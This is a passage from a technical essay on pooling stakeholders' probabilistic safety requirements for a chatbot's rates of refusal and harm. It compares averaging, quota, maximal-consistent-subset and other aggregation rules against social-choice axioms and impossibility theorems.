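*p*₁ⱼ^*w*₁ × *p*₂ⱼ^*w*₂ × … × *p*ₙⱼ^*w*ₙ,

and dividing by the total over all outcomes makes the probabilities add up to one. With middling probabilities, this makes little difference. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be eradicated by 2030. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 50% and the geometric average is about 49%.

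Safety limits are usually much smaller, and at that scale the two averages differ more. Caps of 0.01% and 1% have an ordinary average of about 0.5% but a geometric average of about 0.1%. For caps of 1% and 5%, the geometric average is about 2.3% instead of 3%. This seems to be an advantage of the geometric average if people think about rare harms in factors of ten.

But geometric averaging is usable for requirements only if every stakeholder sets a cap above zero and well below 100%. A stakeholder who allows no harm can bring the pooled cap down to zero with any positive weight, because a product with a factor of zero is zero. A stakeholder without a cap can raise the pooled cap to 100%. For example, harm is the only outcome with a positive probability in both the regulator's (0, 0.98, 0.02) and the customer's (0, 0, 1), so their geometric average after rescaling is (0, 0, 1), a chatbot that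 always does harm. The formula for pooling intervals in Bauer and Karge's *Multi-Agent Opinion Pooling by Voting for Bins* also gives an upper limit of 100% here. The geometric averages of the regulator's and the customer's distributions fill the whole triangle, just as the hull does. With three or more outcomes, the pooled set can also have curved sides and fail to be convex.

### Counting approvals

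The *quota rule* accepts a distribution if at least *k* of the *n* stakeholders accept it. With *k* = 1 it gives the union of their sets, and with *k* = *n* it gives the intersection. For any other *k*, an engineer can intersect the sets within each group of *k* stakeholders and then take the union of these intersections.

If everyone limits the same outcome, a quota of *k* sets the pooled limit at the *k*-th highest individual limit. Suppose five regulators cap harm at 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 50%. A quota of three gives a cap of 1%, while an equally weighted average gives 10.8%. No regulator here gains by exaggerating under the quota. If the regulator with the 50% cap asked for 100% and the one with the 0.1% cap asked for zero, the pooled cap would still be 1%.

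With several outcomes, the pooled set is usually not convex. Suppose a chatbot passes if at least two of the regulator, the customer and the hospital (5 × refused + 100 × harmful ≤ 1.5) accept it. The regulator and the hospital accept a chatbot with distribution (0.70, 0.30, 0), and the regulator and the customer accept one with distribution (0.98, 0, 0.02), so both pass. If the operator splits traffic evenly between them, the service's distribution is (0.84, 0.15, 0.01). The customer rejects the service because it refuses too often, and the hospital rejects it because its average loss is 1.75, above the limit of 1.5. Only the regulator accepts it, so it fails.

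Under this rule, a stakeholder who has no view on a risk counts as approving any level of it. If a regulator votes with two customers who have no views on harm, a quota of two accepts the chatbot that always does harm. A majority can also overrule the one stakeholder whom a failure would hurt. The group doesn't have to assign weights to its members, but it has to choose *k*, and it may need to exempt some legal limits from the vote. Apart from these problems, the rule suits requirements at least as well as opinions, because it counts approvals.

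A voting method that works for opinions can fail badly when used for requirements. Bauer and Karge's *Voting for Bins* divides the range from 0 to 100% into equal bins. Each voter has a range of probabilities for some event and votes for the bin that overlaps most with that range, or for several bins if they tie. The bin with the most votes wins. Bauer and Karge ran simulations with 1,000 rounds per setting and scored the pooled ranges for being narrow and for containing the true probability. Their method scored better than convex, linear and geometric pooling. Its guarantee of picking the right bin with a given probability assumes that voters are independent and on average more likely to vote for the right bin than for any wrong one. With 150 voters and a difference of 30 percentage points between those likelihoods, the group can use 43 bins and still have at least a 90% chance of picking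 the right one.

Requirements have no correct bin, so this guarantee does not apply to them. With 43 bins, the lowest covers harm rates from 0 to 2.3%. If every stakeholder caps harm at 0.1%, this bin gets all the votes, and a chatbot with a harm rate of 2% passes although every stakeholder rejects it. If nobody sets a cap, all the bins tie and the method returns the empty set, so every chatbot fails even though nobody objected to any of them.

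### Finding groups that can agree

A quota may be too high for the stakeholders involved, which leaves nothing to deploy, or lower than necessary. The rule of *maximal consistent subsets* instead depends on which stakeholders can agree. A group of stakeholders is maximal if its members accept some distribution in common and adding anyone else would leave them with none. The rule intersects the sets within each maximal group and takes the union of the results. Destercke and Antoine, in *Combining imprecise probability masses with maximal coherent subsets*, trace its use for conflicting opinions to Walley in 1982 and to Moral and del Sagrado in 1997.

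The rule has no effect if everyone accepts a perfect chatbot that no one can build, because the stakeholders then form a single group. The developer should therefore apply the rule only to achievable distributions. If conversations are split between the cautious and permissive versions of the chatbot, the safety team needs at least 50% to go to the cautious version, the regulator needs at least 75%, and the customer accepts at most 58%.

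Destercke and Antoine describe a quick method for intervals like these. It moves up from 0%, adding each stakeholder where their interval begins and removing them where it ends. Whenever an end comes directly after a beginning, it records the current group before removing anyone. Here the customer's interval runs from 0% to 58%, the safety team's from 50% to 100%, and the regulator's from 75% to 100%. The method records the customer with the safety team at 58%, and the safety team with the regulator at 100%. The pooled specification therefore allows a share of 50% to 58%, or of 75% to 100%, where the members of each group overlap. For general credal sets, finding all such groups is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

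Adding a stricter stakeholder can make this specification looser. Suppose another customer joins and caps refusals at 7.8%, which allows at most 40% of conversations to go to the cautious version. This customer can agree with the other customer but not with the safety team or the regulator. The two customers form a new group, which adds every share from 0 to 40% to the specification. The developer may now deploy the permissive version alone, with a harm rate of 0.9%. An extreme demand can therefore allow a product that the safety team rejects, whereas under intersection it can block a product.

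Destercke and Antoine tested the rule on beliefs by combining decision trees, simple programs that each assign an object to a class. With 50 trees on satellite images, the union of the five largest groups' results included the right class in 97% of cases, compared with 89% for an ordinary vote. But the union often included several classes, and when the rule had to choose one, it was right in only 85% of cases. Destercke and Antoine warn that the union can quickly become uninformative. In a safety specification, an uninformative union would permit nearly everything.

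Their paper also describes how Moral and del Sagrado loosen bounds until they are compatible. A minimum *l* becomes ε*l* and a maximum *u* becomes ε*u* + (1 − ε), with ε as close to 1 as possible. For the news editors who want at least 60% local news and at least 60% sport, setting ε to 5/6 lowers both minimums to 50%, which looks fair. But if one of them also caps false stories at 0.3%, the same formula raises that cap to about 17%. When the bounds express opinions, the formula spreads doubt evenly over everything the sources reported. A group that pools requirements should instead loosen only the limits that conflict, and somebody has to decide which of those to loosen.

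### Averaging the groups

A simpler approach would be to intersect the sets if they overlap and to use the hull if they don't. Troffaes (2006), in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, objects that a tiny change in one opinion can then transform the result. Suppose a news app has only local news and sport. One editor wants at least 60% local news and the other wants at least 40% sport, so only a 60–40 split satisfies both. If the first editor asks for 61% instead, the sets no longer overlap, so the rule switches to the hull, which allows any split.

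Destercke and Antoine suggest averaging the groups' intersections, weighting each by its group's number of members. In the chatbot example, before the stricter customer joins, each group has two members, so the average runs from 62.5% to about 79%. Every share in this range meets the limit of the safety team, which belongs to both groups. The regulator accepts only shares from 75% upwards, and the customer accepts none in the range.

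Troffaes gives a more flexible version:

1. List every group whose members can agree, not only the maximal ones, and include the empty group, which accepts everything.
2. Give each group a weight, so that the weights add up to one.
3. For each expert, add up the weights of the groups whose intersection lies inside that expert's set. This total must be at least the "trust" that a modeller has assigned to the expert.
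4. For each quantity of interest, use a linear program to find the lowest and highest averages that such weights allow.

If every expert has a trust of 1, the result is the intersection. If no two experts can agree and their trusts add up to 1, the result is an ordinary weighted average. The modeller can also set an upper limit on trust. Troffaes thinks it "a bit ridiculous" to insist on exact weights when the opinions are imprecise.

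If trust means authority, this rule still works better than most when applied to requirements. A trust of 1 gives a stakeholder a veto, so the group can protect the safety team's limit completely and still make the regulator and the customer compromise. With a trust of 1 for the safety team, 0.8 for the regulator and 0.2 for the customer, the cautious version's share must be between 70% and about 92%. The highest harm rate this allows is 0.34%, only slightly above the regulator's cap.

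The weights must be chosen carefully, however. If no two experts can agree and their trusts add up to only 0.8, the remaining 0.2 goes to the empty group. That 0.2 represents ignorance in a belief set, but in a specification it permits a harm rate of at least 20%, whatever limits the stakeholders set. Troffaes points out that trust also depends on who else is in the group, so it can't be a fixed rating of each person. For example, the trusts of two stakeholders who can't agree must add up to one or less.

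### The closest compromise

A group can also look for the distribution that is closest to all of its members' sets. It chooses a distribution *q* and one member *p*ᵢ of each set so as to minimise

*w*₁*D*(*q*, *p*₁) + … + *w*ₙ*D*(*q*, *p*ₙ),

where *D* measures how different two distributions are. If the sets overlap, the minimum is zero and the solutions are exactly the members of the intersection. If they don't, the result is a compromise between them, and a small change in one set generally moves it only slightly.

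The choice of *D* determines the kind of average. Candidates include the squared distance and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or relative entropy, which is the sum of *q*ⱼ log(*q*ⱼ/*p*ᵢⱼ) over all outcomes *j*. For single opinions, *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) pairs squared distance with ordinary averaging and a generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence with geometric averaging. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016) mentions that engineers use the geometric version, which they call the "Kullback–Leibler average", to combine measurements from different places.

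For sets, the same calculation finds the nearest members and averages them. Suppose one editor wants at least 90% local news and the other wants at least 60% sport, which leaves at most 40% for local news. With equal weights, squared distance gives 65% local news and relative entropy gives about 71%. Relative entropy lands closer to the first editor's 90% because it penalizes moves away from probabilities near 0 or 100% more heavily. That may be reasonable for rare harms, but for news it is hard to see why an editor with an extreme demand should get more influence.

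The table compares several rules for the two chatbot versions, with equal weights where a rule needs them. The safety team caps harm at 0.5%, the regulator caps it at 0.3%, and the customer caps refusals at 10%.

| Rule | Share of the cautious version | Highest harm rate | Highest refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | none | – | – |
| Closest compromise, squared distance | 67% | 0.37% | 11% |
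| Average of the maximal groups | 62.5–79% | 0.40% | 12.5% |
| Quota of two, or maximal groups | 50–58% or 75–100% | 0.50% | 15% |
| Weighted average | 42–86% | 0.57% | 13.3% |
| Hull | 0–100% | 0.90% | 15% |

Averaging does much less damage here than it did in the triangle. The customer still sets no limit on harm, but the worst available version has a harm rate of 0.9% instead of 100%. A developer who averages should therefore restrict each set to achievable distributions first. Adding the achievable set to the list as another stakeholder's set isn't enough, because the rule would then average it with the others and might return a chatbot that nobody can build.

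The closest compromise breaks both the regulator's limit and the customer's. When the sets don't overlap, the rule determines which limits to violate and by how much, so its distance should reflect how bad each violation is. Squared distance ignores what the outcomes mean. A chatbot with a harm rate of 0.9% has three times the harm that the regulator allows, but squared distance treats that excess of 0.6 percentage points the same as the gap between refusal rates of 10% and 10.6%.

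### Rules built for conflicting opinions

Bronevich and Rozenberg measure a conflict instead of removing it. For two distributions, their rule keeps the smaller probability of each outcome and defines the contradiction as 1 minus the sum of those probabilities. With (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), it keeps (0.2, 0.2, 0.4), so the contradiction is 0.2. Adding a third distribution, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), reduces the result to (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and raises the contradiction to 0.4. For credal sets, they apply the rule to each pair of members, one from each set, and keep the results that no other result improves on. If the sets overlap, these results include every distribution in the intersection, with no contradiction, but may also include results with some contradiction.

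For the editors who each want at least 60% for a different topic, the rule keeps 40% local news and 40% sport and leaves 20% in contradiction. The editors can see from this how much of the app they still have to negotiate, but the result isn't a specification until somebody decides what may fill the remaining 20%. Bronevich and Rozenberg follow classical logic, where a contradiction implies anything, and a requirement that allowed anything in a fifth of cases would be useless for safety. The rule needs no weights, but it too counts a percentage point of harm the same as a percentage point of refusals.

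Benavoli and Antonucci (2009), in *Aggregating Imprecise Probabilistic Knowledge*, propose that sources may conflict because some are unreliable. Each source reports what it would believe in each of its possible states, such as "reliable" and "unreliable", and how probable those states are. The rule then calculates how probable each state would be if a given answer were true. A "fusion centre" combines these probabilities, assuming that the sources' states are independent given the true answer. The centre then adds its own prior opinion and updates on whatever it knows or infers about the sources' states.

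Their test case is a puzzle by Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of contusion and a 1% chance of a tumour. Standard rules that multiply the opinions make a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis neither doctor excludes. Benavoli and Antonucci suppose instead that each doctor is reliable with probability 0.8 and that an unreliable doctor's opinion contains no information. If both are reliable, the answer is still a tumour, but such a sharp conflict suggests that at least one is not. In that case, meningitis and contusion each have a probability between about 33% and 50%, and a tumour has a probability of at most about 33%.

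This is a sensible way to handle conflicting diagnoses, but little of it carries over to requirements, because they have no true answer for the fusion centre to have a prior opinion about. Even for beliefs, the prior matters a lot. Benavoli and Antonucci note that a centre that starts with no information ends with none, whatever the sources report. Zadeh's result isn't puzzling for requirements, since two clinics that each veto the other's favourite chatbot and both tolerate a third would expect to get the third. The reliability figures could make sense only if lawyers were unsure whether a regulation applied. The figures would then represent a belief about which limits are binding, and the developer would still have to decide how much risk of breaking the law to accept.

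In Nau's method, an expert may state several ranges for a probability and attach to each bound a "confidence weight", the share of a fixed betting stake that the expert would risk on it. These bets define a curve that scores each possible probability between 0 and 1. A probability scores 1 if an opponent who believed it would expect no profit from betting against the expert, and the score falls as the expected profit rises. The group's curve is the average of the experts' curves, weighted by the size of their stakes. In one example, an expert says that a probability is at most 40% and another says that it is at least 50%. No probability scores 1 on the group's curve, but the curve peaks at 0.95, so the result isn't empty.

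For requirements, the scores could express how acceptable each distribution is to a stakeholder, and the specification could admit every distribution whose average score reaches a threshold. If all scores were either 0 or 1, this would be the quota rule. Nau's curves are concave, however, so the distributions above a threshold form a convex set, and the developer could mix approved systems and still meet the specification.

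His scale is too coarse for small risks. A regulator who bet the whole stake on a 2% cap on harm would give a score of 1 at 2%, falling in a straight line to 0 at 100%. A harm rate of 4% would still score 0.98. If a customer with no limit on harm had an equal stake, a threshold of 0.98 on the average score would allow a harm rate of almost 6%. The group would need steeper curves that can fall below zero, but stakeholders would then have a reason to exaggerate how steep theirs were. Weights based on betting stakes would also give the most influence to whoever could afford to risk the most money, and patients are unlikely to be in that position.

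## Which axioms each rule satisfies

Every rule so far has failed some test. To find out whether any rule could pass them all, social choice theorists state the tests as *axioms*, conditions that a rule should meet whatever sets the stakeholders submit. Sometimes they can prove that no rule meets every axiom on a list, and the group then has to decide which one to give up.

### Pooling single distributions

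The best-known axioms are for people who each have a single distribution and want a single distribution for the group. One axiom requires the result to be the same whether the group pools its opinions before or after everyone learns the same fact. Another requires it to be the same whether the group pools before or after merging outcomes, such as light rain and heavy rain into "rain".

Linear pooling, a weighted average, fails the first condition. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine Daniel and Fang at a horse race. Suppose Daniel thinks it 80% likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and gives her a 60% chance of winning today if she did. Fang's figures are 20% and 30%. If both learn that Sugar won yesterday and then average their opinions with equal weights, they give her a 45% chance of winning today. If they average first and then learn the news, they give her (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) /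 (0.8 + 0.2) = 54%. Daniel thought the news more likely than Fang did, so conditioning the average raises his weight from 50% to 80%.

Madansky proved in 1964 that a linear pool always avoids such discrepancies only if one person has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew are not very troubled by this. Daniel has just turned out to be the better forecaster, so raising his weight seems reasonable.

Geometric pooling multiplies probabilities and rescales them. It commutes with conditioning, because conditioning multiplies each person's remaining probabilities by a constant, which the rescaling cancels. But it doesn't commute with merging. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, Rodrigo and Stefan both give dry weather a probability of 50%. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and Stefan gives the reverse. If they pool all three outcomes, their disagreement about the kind of rain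 raises the probability of dry weather to about 51.5%. If they merge the two kinds of rain first, it stays at 50%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* recommends linear pooling partly to avoid this problem.

With at least three outcomes, a rule must be a dictatorship if it commutes with both merging and conditioning and keeps any probability on which all members agree. Because the rule commutes with merging, the group's probability for an event can depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Since the probabilities of separate events add up, the formula *G* that combines the members' probabilities must satisfy *G*(*a* + *b*) = *G*(*a*) + *G*(*b*), where *a* and *b* are lists with one probability per member. The only solutions that never give a negative probability are weighted sums, so the rule is linear pooling, which commutes with conditioning only if it is a dictatorship.

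### Letting the answer be a set

Stewart and Ojea Quintana avoid this result by letting the group's opinion be a set, the convex hull of the members' distributions, and restating each axiom for sets of probabilities. The hull gives an event every probability from the members' lowest to their highest, so this range depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the rule commutes with merging.

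The horse race illustrates the idea behind their proof for conditioning. Conditioning a mixture produces a mixture of the conditioned distributions, but with different weights, so a rule with fixed weights can give different results depending on whether we combine or condition first. The order doesn't matter for the hull because it contains the mixtures for all possible weights, and every mixture of the conditioned distributions comes from some mixture of the original ones. Sugar's chance of winning today therefore ranges from 30% to 60% in either order.

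The hull rule also preserves unanimous opinions and has no dictator, so it meets a combination of axioms that no rule that returns a single distribution can meet. It can do this because it doesn't have to choose one distribution. The mixtures it adds are not needed. Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that the list of the members' distributions, without any mixtures, meets the same axioms and, unlike the hull, preserves independence too.

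With at least three outcomes, weighted averages are the only formulas that turn the members' probabilities for an event into a group probability and yield a proper distribution whatever the members think. The hull can also be characterised as the set of results from all these averages, so a group that adopts it does not choose among the weights.

One axiom from the literature fails. It says that when a single member learns something, the pooled opinion should change as though everyone had learned it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept this failure because information that only one member has is not yet common ground.

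They leave the case of people who start with sets to later work, but the two arguments about order also apply to that case. Merging outcomes in a mixture gives the same result as merging them in each distribution and then mixing with the same weights, and the reweighting works for any distributions taken from the members' sets.

### Nine axioms for requirements

The axiom that a combined value must lie between the members' values is doubtful for opinions but can be sound for requirements. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident of a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of it. Each may have evidence that the other lacks, so the pair could reasonably be more than 97% confident together, which the axiom would forbid. But if one regulator caps harm at 2% and another at 3%, their similar caps give no reason to permit 4% or to insist on 1%.

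The following axioms cover most of what a group might want from a pooled specification. Each stakeholder's set is closed, convex and not empty.

1. **Keep what all accept.** If every stakeholder accepts a distribution, so does the group.
2. **Respect every rejection.** If any stakeholder rejects a distribution, so does the group.
3. **Respect unanimous rejection.** If every stakeholder rejects a distribution, so does the group.
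4. **Never empty.** The group always accepts something.
5. **Convex.** The group accepts every mixture of distributions that it accepts.
6. **Ignore the indifferent.** Adding a stakeholder who accepts the whole simplex changes nothing.
7. **Ignore duplicates.** Adding a stakeholder with the same set as an existing one changes nothing.
8. **Merging.** Pooling and then merging outcomes gives the same set as merging and then pooling.
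9. **Conditioning.** Pooling and then conditioning gives the same set as conditioning and then pooling.

Some of these axioms are more compelling than others. The seventh stops a company from gaining influence by registering its subsidiaries as separate stakeholders, but it also means that a million customers with the same complaint count no more than one customer does. The fifth matters mainly to operators who want to split traffic between approved versions, or to engineers whose software needs convex sets.

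The table assumes equal weights for the average, and a quota of at least two but fewer than all of the stakeholders.

| Axiom | Intersection | Hull | Weighted average | Quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Keep what all accept | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Respect every rejection | yes | no | no | no |
| 3. Respect unanimous rejection | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4. Never empty | no | yes | yes | no |
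| 5. Convex | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6. Ignore the indifferent | yes | no | no | no |
| 7. Ignore duplicates | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8. Merging | no | yes | yes | no |
| 9. Conditioning | no | yes | no | no |

The examples of the regulator, who caps harm at 2%, and the customer, who caps refusals at 10%, settle several of these entries. Their hull contains (0, 0.5, 0.5) and their average contains (0, 0.49, 0.51), although both reject each of these distributions. The remaining entries that might cause doubt have short proofs:

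- **Never empty.** If three editors each want at least 60% of a different topic, no two can agree, so a quota of two returns nothing, and neither does intersection.
- **Convex.** A weighted average of convex sets is convex because a mixture of two averages is the average of two mixtures, each inside its own stakeholder's set. The quota rule fails because different groups of stakeholders may approve two systems, while too few approve their mixture.
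- **Ignore the indifferent.** A cap of 1% averaged with no cap gives 50.5%, and the hull becomes the whole simplex. Under a quota of two, caps of 1%, 2% and 5% give a pooled cap of 2%. A newcomer with no cap raises it to 5%.
- **Ignore duplicates.** Caps of 1% and 5% average to 3%, but if the stricter regulator registers twice the average falls to 2.3%. In the quota example, a second copy of the 5% regulator raises the pooled cap from 2% to 5%.
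- **Merging.** Suppose the group merges refusals and harmful replies into "unhelpful". The regulator and the customer each accept some distribution with 100% unhelpful replies, so intersecting after the merger gives no limit at all. Intersecting first gives a limit of 12%.
- **Conditioning.** Among replies that are not refusals, each stakeholder's set by itself allows 100% to be harmful. Intersecting first allows at most 0.02/0.90, or about 2.2%. The average fails even for single distributions, as Daniel and Fang show.

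The last two counterexamples also work for a quota of two if a third stakeholder accepts only the perfect chatbot, (1, 0, 0).

Intersection's failure on merging is less serious than it looks, because the axiom comes from work on opinions. There, merging keeps every total that some distribution in the set produces. If a doctor's belief set allows 5% mild and 5% severe side effects, it allows 10% side effects. For a requirement, it would also be reasonable to keep a total only if *every* way of splitting it is acceptable. The regulator would then accept at most 2% unhelpful replies, since they might all be harmful, and the customer at most 10%, since they might all be refusals.

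With this stricter merging, intersection gives a limit of 2% whether we merge or pool first. Intersection always satisfies the axiom, because the group accepts every split exactly when each member accepts every split. The hull now fails, because merging first gives a limit of 10%, while pooling first gives the whole triangle and therefore no limit. The merging axiom thus favours the hull only under the reading that suits opinions. In practice, an engineer should intersect requirements at the finest available level of detail and merge outcomes afterwards, if at all.

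### Two impossibilities

No rule can satisfy both the second axiom and the fourth, because two stakeholders' sets may not overlap, as with the editor who wants at least 60% local news and the editor who wants at least 60% sport. At least one of them would reject any distribution the rule returned, so a rule that respects every rejection must return nothing.

A group can avoid this result by refusing to pool sets that don't overlap, but that is equivalent to returning the empty set. The same proof applies if the sets overlap only in distributions that nobody can achieve and the group excludes those distributions.

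Suppose the group therefore settles for the third axiom, which lets it overrule some stakeholders but never all of them at once. Suppose it also requires the pooled set to be convex and nonempty. If two stakeholders have closed sets *A* and *B* that don't overlap, the pooled set must then lie entirely inside one of them.

To see why, suppose that it contained a point *a* from *A* and a point *b* from *B*. By convexity it would contain the whole line segment between them, and by the third axiom every point on that segment would lie in *A* or *B*. Because *A* is closed, there is a last point *c* on the way from *a* to *b* that belongs to *A*, and *c* isn't *b*. Every point after *c* belongs to *B*, and *B* is also closed, so *c* belongs to *B* too. This contradicts the assumption that *A* and *B* don't overlap.

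The rule therefore has to favor one stakeholder's set, which it can't do if it treats stakeholders alike and outcomes alike. Treating stakeholders alike means that the result doesn't depend on who submitted which set. Treating outcomes alike means that if everyone swaps two outcomes in their requirements, the result changes only by the same swap. Swapping "local news" and "sport" turns each editor's set into the other's. The two submitted sets are then the same as before, so the first condition requires the same result, but the second requires the swapped result, which lies in the other editor's set. Since the two sets have no point in common, no result can meet both conditions.

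The group must give up at least one of these demands:

| What the group gives up | What it can do about the editors |
| --- | --- |
| A result that is never empty | Publish nothing until they agree |
| Convexity | Accept at least 60% of either topic, but no even split |
| Respect for unanimous rejection | Accept an even split, which both editors reject |
| Equal treatment of stakeholders | Let the senior editor decide |
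| Equal treatment of outcomes | Prefer local news whenever the editors conflict |

For safety, the axiom that all outcomes be treated alike is probably the easiest to give up, since nobody thinks harm and refusals are interchangeable. A group could then intersect its members' sets when they overlap, and otherwise adopt the set with the lowest maximum harm rate. The result wouldn't depend on which stakeholder holds which set. However, a stakeholder who demands zero harm would win nearly every conflict, even if only a chatbot that refuses everything could meet that demand.

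If convexity matters less, the rule of maximal consistent subsets does well. It intersects the sets within each group of stakeholders that can agree and can't add another member without losing agreement, then takes the union of those intersections. The result is never empty and contains nothing that everyone rejects. A stakeholder with no requirement joins every group, and a duplicate joins the same groups as the original, so neither changes the result. The rule treats all stakeholders alike and all outcomes alike, so by the second proof its result can't always be convex. The result also tends to loosen when a stricter stakeholder joins, which the table's axioms don't cover.

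### Arrow's theorem for sets

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule for three or more options can't satisfy a short list of plausible axioms unless one voter always decides. Casanova, Miranda and Zaffalon extend this result to credal sets in *Joint desirability foundations of social choice and opinion pooling*.

An opinion can be described by the bets its holder wants. A *gamble* pays or costs an amount that depends on the outcome. Roughly, someone with a credal set desires a gamble if its expected value is positive under every distribution in the set. A person with a large credal set therefore desires few gambles, and a person who knows nothing desires only those that can win but never lose. If the group desires exactly the gambles that all its members desire, its credal set is the hull of the members' credal sets.

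Their version of Arrow's theorem has these conditions:

- **At least three outcomes.**
- **Completeness.** For every gamble except zero, the group desires either the gamble or its opposite. In terms of probabilities, this forces the group to have a single distribution.
- **Unlimited domain.** The rule works for every combination of complete opinions.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every member desires a gamble, so does the group.
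- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Whether the group desires a gamble depends only on which members desire it.

Any rule that meets all of these has a dictator, a member whose desired gambles the group always desires.

A group is *decisive* if the rule accepts every gamble its members all desire. By weak Pareto, all stakeholders together are decisive. The proof splits a decisive group in two and chooses gambles *f* and *g* so that everyone in the group desires *g*, the first half desires *f*, the second half desires −*f*, and only the first half desires *f* + *g*. The rule must accept *g*, and completeness forces it to accept *f* or −*f* as well. If it accepts *f*, it must also accept *f* + *g*, so the first half has prevailed alone. If it accepts −*f*, the second half has prevailed alone. Casanova and colleagues show that a subgroup that prevails alone on one gamble is decisive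 for all gambles. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person.

Without completeness, the group can decline both *f* and −*f*, and the shrinking stops. The other axioms then imply an *oligarchy*, a fixed set of members such that the group desires exactly what all of them desire. If the rule must also treat members alike, the oligarchy includes everyone and the result is the hull. Casanova and colleagues call this a democracy, and find that a group can have one only if it gives up completeness.

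In one example, four friends are planning a weekend. Alice is certain of sun, Bob is certain that it won't rain, Carol thinks sun is more likely than cloud, and David has no idea. In a democracy, the group would have no idea either. An oligarchy of Alice and Carol would have Carol's opinion, since Alice's certainty is one of the possibilities that Carol allows.

Independence is the most problematic of these axioms. Suppose one expert expects a gamble to lose 0.1 and another expects it to gain 100. In a second case, the first expert expects it to lose 100 and the other expects it to gain 0.1. Independence requires the group to treat the two cases alike because the same expert desires the gamble in both. Casanova and colleagues think this can suit votes, where only the number of supporters should matter, but conflicts with the aim of pooling opinions.

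For requirements, a gamble corresponds to a linear limit that a set may guarantee. Weak Pareto then means that the pooled set guarantees any limit that every stakeholder's set guarantees. All four rules in the table satisfy this attractive axiom because everything they return lies inside the hull. The box violates it, because it loosened the hospital's limit on average loss even when the hospital was the only stakeholder.

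Independence is much harder to defend here. Neither the regulator's set nor the customer's guarantees that at most 12% of replies are unhelpful, but the two limits together do. If the regulator and the customer had no requirements, neither set would guarantee this either. By independence, the pooled set must guarantee the 12% limit in both cases or in neither. A group that adopted this axiom would have to ignore the combined consequences of its members' demands. The theorem that leads from equal treatment to the hull is therefore not a reason to use the hull for a safety specification.

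Casanova and colleagues call a member a "dictator" if that member's credal set always contains the group's set. When the sets represent requirements, such a dictator is only a stakeholder with a veto, and intersection gives every stakeholder a veto. They prove that a rule that works for all opinions has at most one dictator, because two dictators could hold opinions that no coherent set can combine. This is the conflict between respecting every rejection and never returning the empty set.

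The paper also discusses a condition from Walley, an early theorist of imprecise probability, that requires intersection whenever the members' opinions are compatible. This condition is incompatible with the paper's other axioms, including independence. Walley considered it desirable, and for requirements it is surely better than independence.

### Agreement for opposed reasons

People may all approve the same system because they disagree both about what it will do and about what they want, so even unanimous approval may not be safe for a pooling rule to follow.

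Suppose a developer proposes a new filter for the chatbot. If the filter is strict, the chatbot will refuse 20% of requests and do no harm. If it is lax, the chatbot will refuse 5% and do harm in 4% of cases. The regulator is 90% sure that the filter is strict, so it expects a harm rate of 0.4% and approves. The customer is 90% sure that it is lax, expects a refusal rate of 6.5%, and also approves. No single probability that the filter is strict would satisfy both, because the regulator needs it to be at least 50% and the customer needs it to be at most a third.

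Mongin (2016) calls this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. He criticizes the Pareto principle, under which a group should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. He argues that an observer who acts on other people's preferences must base that decision on those people's own reasons. Here the regulator's reason is that the filter is strict and the customer's is that it is lax, so an observer can't accept both. This can happen even when both people are rational.

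In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both want it to require a two-thirds majority, because each group believes it has the support of more than two-thirds of voters. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) cites the standard example, a duel, and adds a case in which everyone has the same values. All the experts value a risky option at 100, but they reach that figure from such different beliefs that a decision-maker may doubt it and choose something safer.

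One argument for honouring spurious agreements is democratic sovereignty, which Mongin distinguishes from the Pareto principle. Under democratic sovereignty, a unanimous decision is legitimate because the people concerned made it, whatever their reasons. If the regulator and the customer both sign a contract for the new filter, they may well be bound by it, but their signatures are not evidence that the chatbot meets their requirements.

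According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), earlier work by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin showed that the Pareto principle leads to dictatorship when people who each hold a single probability distribution disagree in their beliefs. The paper proves a similar result for a more general class of preferences, so giving the group a more flexible way to represent uncertainty doesn't remove the problem. Levi, who defended the hull for opinions, rejected the Pareto principle instead.

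If people share values, their agreement is less suspect. Kyburg and Pittarelli note that when everyone has the same utilities and thinks the same action is best, that action is also best under every mixture of their beliefs. The convex hull therefore preserves this kind of agreement.

### What a shared world model removes

Acceptable sets avoid much of this problem because stakeholders state them before anyone predicts what a system will do. The regulator accepts at most 2% harm whether or not the filter is strict. A single world model then makes the prediction for everyone. If the model gives the filter a 50% chance of being strict, the chatbot's expected refusal rate is 12.5%, and the customer's requirement is not met, whatever the customer believes about the filter.

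The stakeholders still have to agree on the model, which can be difficult if they start with different beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) restates two results from Danan and colleagues (2016). If people's values are sufficiently diverse and the group follows every unanimous preference, its belief set must lie inside the intersection of the belief sets of everyone whose values it counts. If the group follows only agreements among people whose values don't conflict on the matter, its belief set may lie anywhere inside the hull.

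The second condition lets the group discard too much. In an example from Kurata and Nakamura, Ann puts the probability of an event at 60% to 80%, and Bob puts it at 20% to 30%. Each would gain 30 from a reform if the event happens and lose 70 if it doesn't, so the reform is worthwhile only if the probability is at least 70%. Neither can conclude that the reform is at least as good as doing nothing. But a group whose belief set contained only 80%, which is inside the hull, would adopt it.

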